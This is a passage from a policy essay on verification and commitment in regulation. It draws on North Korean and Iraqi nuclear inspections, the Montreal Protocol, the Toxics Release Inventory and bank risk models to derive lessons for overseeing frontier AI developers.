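Iklé's argument applies well to companies, which, like countries, may break a rule if they expect to escape the consequences. A government can impose those consequences through courts and police, which rival states cannot use against each other, but it may hesitate to harm a company it regards as a national asset.

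The argument that verification unlocks cooperation applies less directly within a country. California did not have to show OpenAI that Anthropic would obey SB 53 before it could bind them both. But the argument still applies among companies, since each may be willing to slow down only if it knows that the others will. A government can impose the same rule on all of them and check that they follow it, which no authority can do for rival states. It can't do this for developers abroad, so fear of foreign competition can still weaken a purely domestic rule.

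Inspections that reveal too much are a much smaller problem when a government inspects its own country's companies. A government does not plan to attack its own companies, and it can punish an inspector who leaks their secrets. Companies may still fear that their secrets will leak to competitors, or that a president will use what officials learn against a company he dislikes. The problem becomes more serious when the European Commission demands an American model's weights, because the US government may regard them as a military asset.

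Koonin accepts that governments can oversee companies within their borders, but warns that a developer could relocate if it found the supervision intolerable. This threat is more credible from a small company than from a frontier developer, which would need enormous computing capacity elsewhere. Most of the world's capacity is in the United States, and the US government controls the export of advanced chips, so it is better placed than any other government to maintain its oversight despite such a threat. A smaller country with one promising AI company has more reason to take the threat seriously.

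## Cases from other fields where information and commitment came apart

The record on AI covers only a few years, and information and political commitment often changed together. In the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, for example, American officials learned more about AI hacking and also became more willing to regulate it. In some older cases from arms control, environmental policy and banking, one was much stronger than the other, which makes them easier to study separately. These cases show what can happen, but not how often. They may also exaggerate failure, since few people hear about an inspection that led to a quiet repair.

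### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its agreement to accept IAEA inspections took effect only in April 1992. In May, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the leftover waste. By July the results did not fit the declaration, because the plutonium matched neither the waste nor the history North Korea had given for the fuel, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). North Korea might have had more plutonium than it admitted, but inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

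The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared buildings of a type that usually holds nuclear waste. According to a United Nations account, North Korea had planted trees to disguise them. Samples from the buildings could have helped determine how much plutonium existed, but North Korea refused access, saying they were military sites. On April 1, 1993, the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its agreement and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. North Korea called the discrepancies "a deliberate fabrication" in a memorandum to a treaty conference (United Nations (1995)).

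The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes what followed. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply in May 1993 and again in March 1994. That spring North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that stopped inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for new power reactors, and inspectors stayed at the site for eight years to monitor the freeze. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the US announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a separate programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January. It reportedly tested a nuclear weapon on October 9, 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than 13 years after the IAEA had reported the breach.

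Governments did respond with the freeze, which covered the plants that mattered most at the time. Their information was incomplete throughout, especially about uranium, but by April 1993 the Security Council knew that North Korea was refusing inspections it had agreed to. Knowing more exactly how much plutonium North Korea had would not have made a forceful response less dangerous, and governments had no good answer to Iklé's question about what happens after detection.

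An AI company, unlike North Korea, cannot expel its own government's inspectors from the country, but in both cases refusing access can itself be a breach. The IAEA's board did not have to prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer for denying access to a model, regardless of what the model can do.

### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq had belonged to the same treaty since 1969, and inspectors visited it twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, explains that they saw only the facilities Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre, little more than a quarter of the site. Their job was only to confirm that the declared material was still there. As a result, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme for a decade without the inspectors detecting it, according to Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*.

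This changed after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear material and accept inspections of suspected sites. The first team found bombed buildings stripped of equipment, but it noticed that one site had a far larger electricity supply than it needed for its declared purpose of making transformers. On the second inspection, guards refused to let the team into a military camp. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back gate. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment for enriching uranium. In July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and almost 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. By early 1994 the inspectors had nearly finished removing or destroying what was left of the programme.

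Thorne and Baute differ on how much governments could have known earlier. Thorne writes that the press had speculated but there was no hard information. Baute thinks the many open sources of the late 1980s would have revealed more about Iraq's intentions if combined with information from other states and a fuller declaration from Iraq. Both may be right, since clues are of little use if nobody has the job of putting them together.

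In May 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* points out that states can choose whether to accept it. Governments strengthened the rules once they learned what the old ones had missed, which suggests they had lacked information more than concern. But Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had also made them much more willing to confront Iraq, so the new information may not fully explain why they acted.

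The American voluntary framework for testing AI has the same weakness as inspections in Iraq before 1991. A company can keep a model from being tested by not submitting it, much as Iraq kept buildings at Tuwaitha from being inspected by not declaring them.

Iraq also shows the danger of strong commitment with poor information. Inspections stopped in December 1998 and did not resume until November 2002. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, recalls that in the meantime people took the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence at face value. On March 7, 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The necessary information existed by then, but the governments that had decided to act did not accept it, and the US and its allies invaded that month. Baute had a reputation to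 defend, but the American-led search after the invasion did not contradict his agency's findings.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments also acted on incomplete evidence when they agreed to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were releasing chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroying ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. An international convention in March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

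On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had settled the cause of ozone loss over Antarctica. Forecasts of future ozone loss elsewhere also varied widely. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and scheduled regular scientific reviews. In March 1988 an international panel reported strong evidence that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic loss. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for industrial countries. CFC production has since fallen almost to zero, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

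The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that governments can adopt strict rules before they fully understand a danger, but weaker evidence that they can regulate an industry they cannot observe. CFCs were industrial products made by a limited number of companies, so governments could count what each country produced and traded even while the effects were in dispute. Governments are in a roughly similar position if they can count AI chips but cannot tell how dangerous the resulting models are, and they could limit training compute for the same reason.

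Such a limit would probably meet much more resistance than the limits on CFCs did. Chemical companies could hope to sell substitutes for CFCs, and refrigerators could work with other coolants. A frontier developer has no obvious substitute to offer customers who want the most capable model. The ozone negotiators also had 13 years of research to draw on, although the science was still unsettled.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

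In 1986, after a chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, the US Congress required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released each year. The Environmental Protection Agency put the figures in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Although the law did not limit the releases, reported releases and transfers of the listed chemicals fell by about 45%, or 1.3 billion pounds a year, between 1988 and 1995.

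Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, give much of the credit to public pressure. Residents and environmental groups could compare factories and concentrate on the worst ones, whose operators seemed to fear public disapproval more than official penalties. Some managers also found waste they could cut at a profit. The programme cost the EPA only about $23 million a year. Over the same period, industrial emissions of several ordinary air pollutants with legal limits barely fell, and emissions of two rose by around 5%. Fung and O'Rourke caution that the two groups of chemicals are not strictly comparable, partly because some of the ordinary pollutants are harder to replace.

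The first dispute is over how much of the reported fall in releases was real. Factories estimated their own releases, the EPA inspected about 3% of the factories a year, and up to a third failed to report properly. Some companies achieved "phantom" reductions by reclassifying on-site recycling. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the readings. Errors can also overstate pollution. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland that turned out not to exist.

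Researchers also dispute whether disclosure caused the fall in toxic releases. Nobody tracked these releases nationally before 1987, so researchers cannot compare factories before and after disclosure. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui 2005) instead compares oil refineries with one another. Their toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, as other laws required. Refineries were also cleaner in states with their own goals for reducing toxic chemicals. Earlier studies had found that dirty companies lost stock market value when the data came out. Bui corrected a statistical error in that method and found no significant effect for oil companies.

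Bui concludes that disclosure probably helped mainly because state and local governments used the data to regulate. If so, the inventory is a poor example of information working without commitment, because the commitment came from a different level of government. But refineries are only one industry, and public pressure may have mattered more in others.

Public pressure would be harder to generate under an AI law. People who live beside a factory know that its smoke affects them and can organize, but a model that could help someone build a weapon threatens people who may never have heard of the company. AI developers could also report phantom improvements by narrowing their definition of an incident, just as factories lowered their reported releases by reclassifying recycling.

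### Banks' risk models

Bank regulators received far more information than factory inspectors, but they had trouble interpreting it. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. International rules, set by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, require more capital for riskier assets by giving each asset a risk weight:

required capital = minimum ratio × average risk weight × total assets

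From 1996 banks could use their own models to calculate the capital they needed against market losses, and the Basel II agreement of 2004 extended this to loans. Haldane (2013), in *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, compares this to marking one's own exams. Among 17 large international banks, the average risk weight fell from over 70% in 1993 to below 40% in 2011. With a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets of 8%, a bank with $100 billion of assets needs $5.6 billion of capital if its average risk weight is 70%, but only $3.2 billion if it is 40%. In the years before the 2008 crisis, the 17 banks were borrowing more and more relative to their capital.

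*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) tested whether the official figures had identified the weak banks among about 100 of the world's largest, 37 of which failed or needed government intervention in the crisis. Before the crisis, risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly between the banks that failed and those that survived. A much simpler figure, capital divided by total assets with no weights, averaged 1.2 percentage points lower at the banks that failed. The result was roughly the reverse for 8,500 mostly small American banks, so simple measures are not always better. They seem to work better when banks are complex and use their own models.

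Regulators later tested the models by asking banks how much capital they would hold against identical portfolios. Risk weights differed by a factor of three to five, and in one extreme case one bank's model produced a requirement of $1 of capital while another's produced more than $1,000. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2013) found that the differences were typically larger for more complex trading positions. Outsiders could not work out the reasons from banks' disclosures, whose quality the committee judged "insufficient", Investment Executive reported. Research summarized by the Cato Institute found that banks reported lower default risks for loans they had already moved to the model-based rules than for loans still waiting for approval.

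Basel II did not cause the crisis, which began when the agreement was barely in place. Banks also failed for reasons that risk weights did not measure. The British bank Northern Rock, which suffered a run in September 2007, depended too heavily on borrowing from financial markets, according to the UK parliamentary Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*. Supervisors could have calculated the simple ratio from the accounts they had, but they lacked a good interpretation of the data and perhaps the willingness to distrust the banks' interpretation.

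Frontier AI closely resembles this case. California receives summaries of risk assessments that developers carry out on their own models, using methods they choose. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) warns that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is genuinely transparent. More paperwork may not help. The regulatory return for a British bank grew from about 150 entries in 1974 to more than 7,500 by 2012, and nobody at the regulators foresaw the crisis. The test with identical portfolios is more promising. An AI regulator could ask several developers to assess the same model, and if one called it safe and another dangerous, the regulator would know how far to trust their reports on their own models.

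### When disclosure changes conduct

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies for a 2007 book. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), they found that many failed because the information was poor or companies exploited loopholes. Disclosure works when it changes what readers do and their response changes what the company does. Also in 2007, the political scientist Jonathan Fox distinguished information that reveals how an institution really behaves from information that is public but uninformative. He also distinguished having to answer questions from facing penalties. The banks' risk figures were uninformative in Fox's sense, while North Korea had to answer questions for years before it faced sanctions.

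Shen and colleagues apply this research to laws that make AI developers describe their training data. They identify three fallacies, each a gap between what legislators hope a law will do and what it does.

The specification gap occurs when a law requires the wrong information for its purpose. An author who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book needs a way to search the training data. California's AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary of that data, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that lets people search it.

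The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anybody checks. Nutrition labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often cite as a model, have had this problem. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two agencies responsible for food labels later stopped checking them by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law, looks weaker still, because it names no agency to enforce it and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that honestly reports using copyrighted books may invite a far more expensive lawsuit, so breaking the disclosure law may be cheaper.

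Even accurate information can fail to improve anything, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Customers may not understand it, or may find that every competing product has the same fault. Companies may also respond in ways that legislators did not intend. After the US required labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, apparently because declaring too much sesame was less risky than declaring too little.

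These arguments concern training data, and some matter less for dangerous capabilities. The main readers of a safety report are officials, who should handle technical detail better than shoppers do. But the enforcement gap applies almost equally to safety reports, since a regulator that never checks a report has no more reason to trust it than the FDA had to trust vitamin labels.

### The cases side by side

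The table places the cases by how good the authorities' information was and how committed they were to acting on it.

| | Stronger commitment | Weaker commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | Iraq, 1991–1994: inspectors found the weapons programme and destroyed it | North Korea, 1993–2006: a freeze lasted eight years, then a nuclear test followed |
| | | Toxics Release Inventory: reported releases fell 45% with no federal limit, partly because of other rules |
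| Poorer information | Iraq before 1991: inspections missed the programme | Banks' risk models before 2008: supervisors relied on figures that did not identify the weak banks |
| | Montreal Protocol, 1987: countries cut CFCs and tightened the limits as evidence improved | |
| | Iraq, 2002–2003: governments invaded over a nuclear programme that had not restarted | |

Some of these placements are debatable. Governments' commitment to stopping Iraq was untested before 1991, because they did not know there was anything to stop. Bank supervisors had plenty of data and legal power, but the data was hard to interpret and the supervisors had agreed to rely on the banks' models.

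The most informative comparison is between Iraq after the Gulf War and North Korea. The same agency inspected both countries within two years of each other and found evidence in each that did not fit the official declarations. Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and the Security Council backed the inspectors when Iraq obstructed them. North Korea had not been defeated and could refuse access with few immediate consequences. Inspectors in Iraq soon learned much more because governments were willing to force Iraq to give them access. In North Korea, the discrepancy was still unresolved when the inspectors left in 2002. Commitment determined how much the inspectors could find out, as well as what happened afterwards.

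### Speed, number of firms and measures of harm

These cases moved slowly compared with AI development. About nine months passed between the first discrepancies in North Korea and the IAEA's finding of a breach. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow almost sixfold in nine months. The Basel Committee published its comparisons of banks' models more than four years after the crisis. An AI regulator that took as long would be comparing AI models no longer in use. Such delays are another reason to decide in advance what a bad finding will trigger.

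Frontier AI also involves far fewer companies. About 23,000 firms reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, and American food labels carry hundreds of thousands of claims, so regulators in those fields could plausibly say that they could not check them all. The US government cannot plausibly say that about five or so frontier developers. But it may hesitate to shut one of them down, much as it hesitates to let a very large bank fail, whereas it can close one factory among thousands with little effect on the economy.

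AI also has no agreed measure of harm. Inspectors could weigh plutonium, and ozone negotiators could count tonnes of CFCs. Training compute is as easy to quantify, but it is only a proxy for danger, and the older cases show the risk of relying too much on any single figure. The Toxics Release Inventory counted a pound of a mild chemical the same as a pound of a potent one, and banks' risk weights fell while the danger grew. Bank regulators have since added a simple ratio of capital to assets as a backstop to banks' risk models. A compute threshold could similarly back up tests of AI models.
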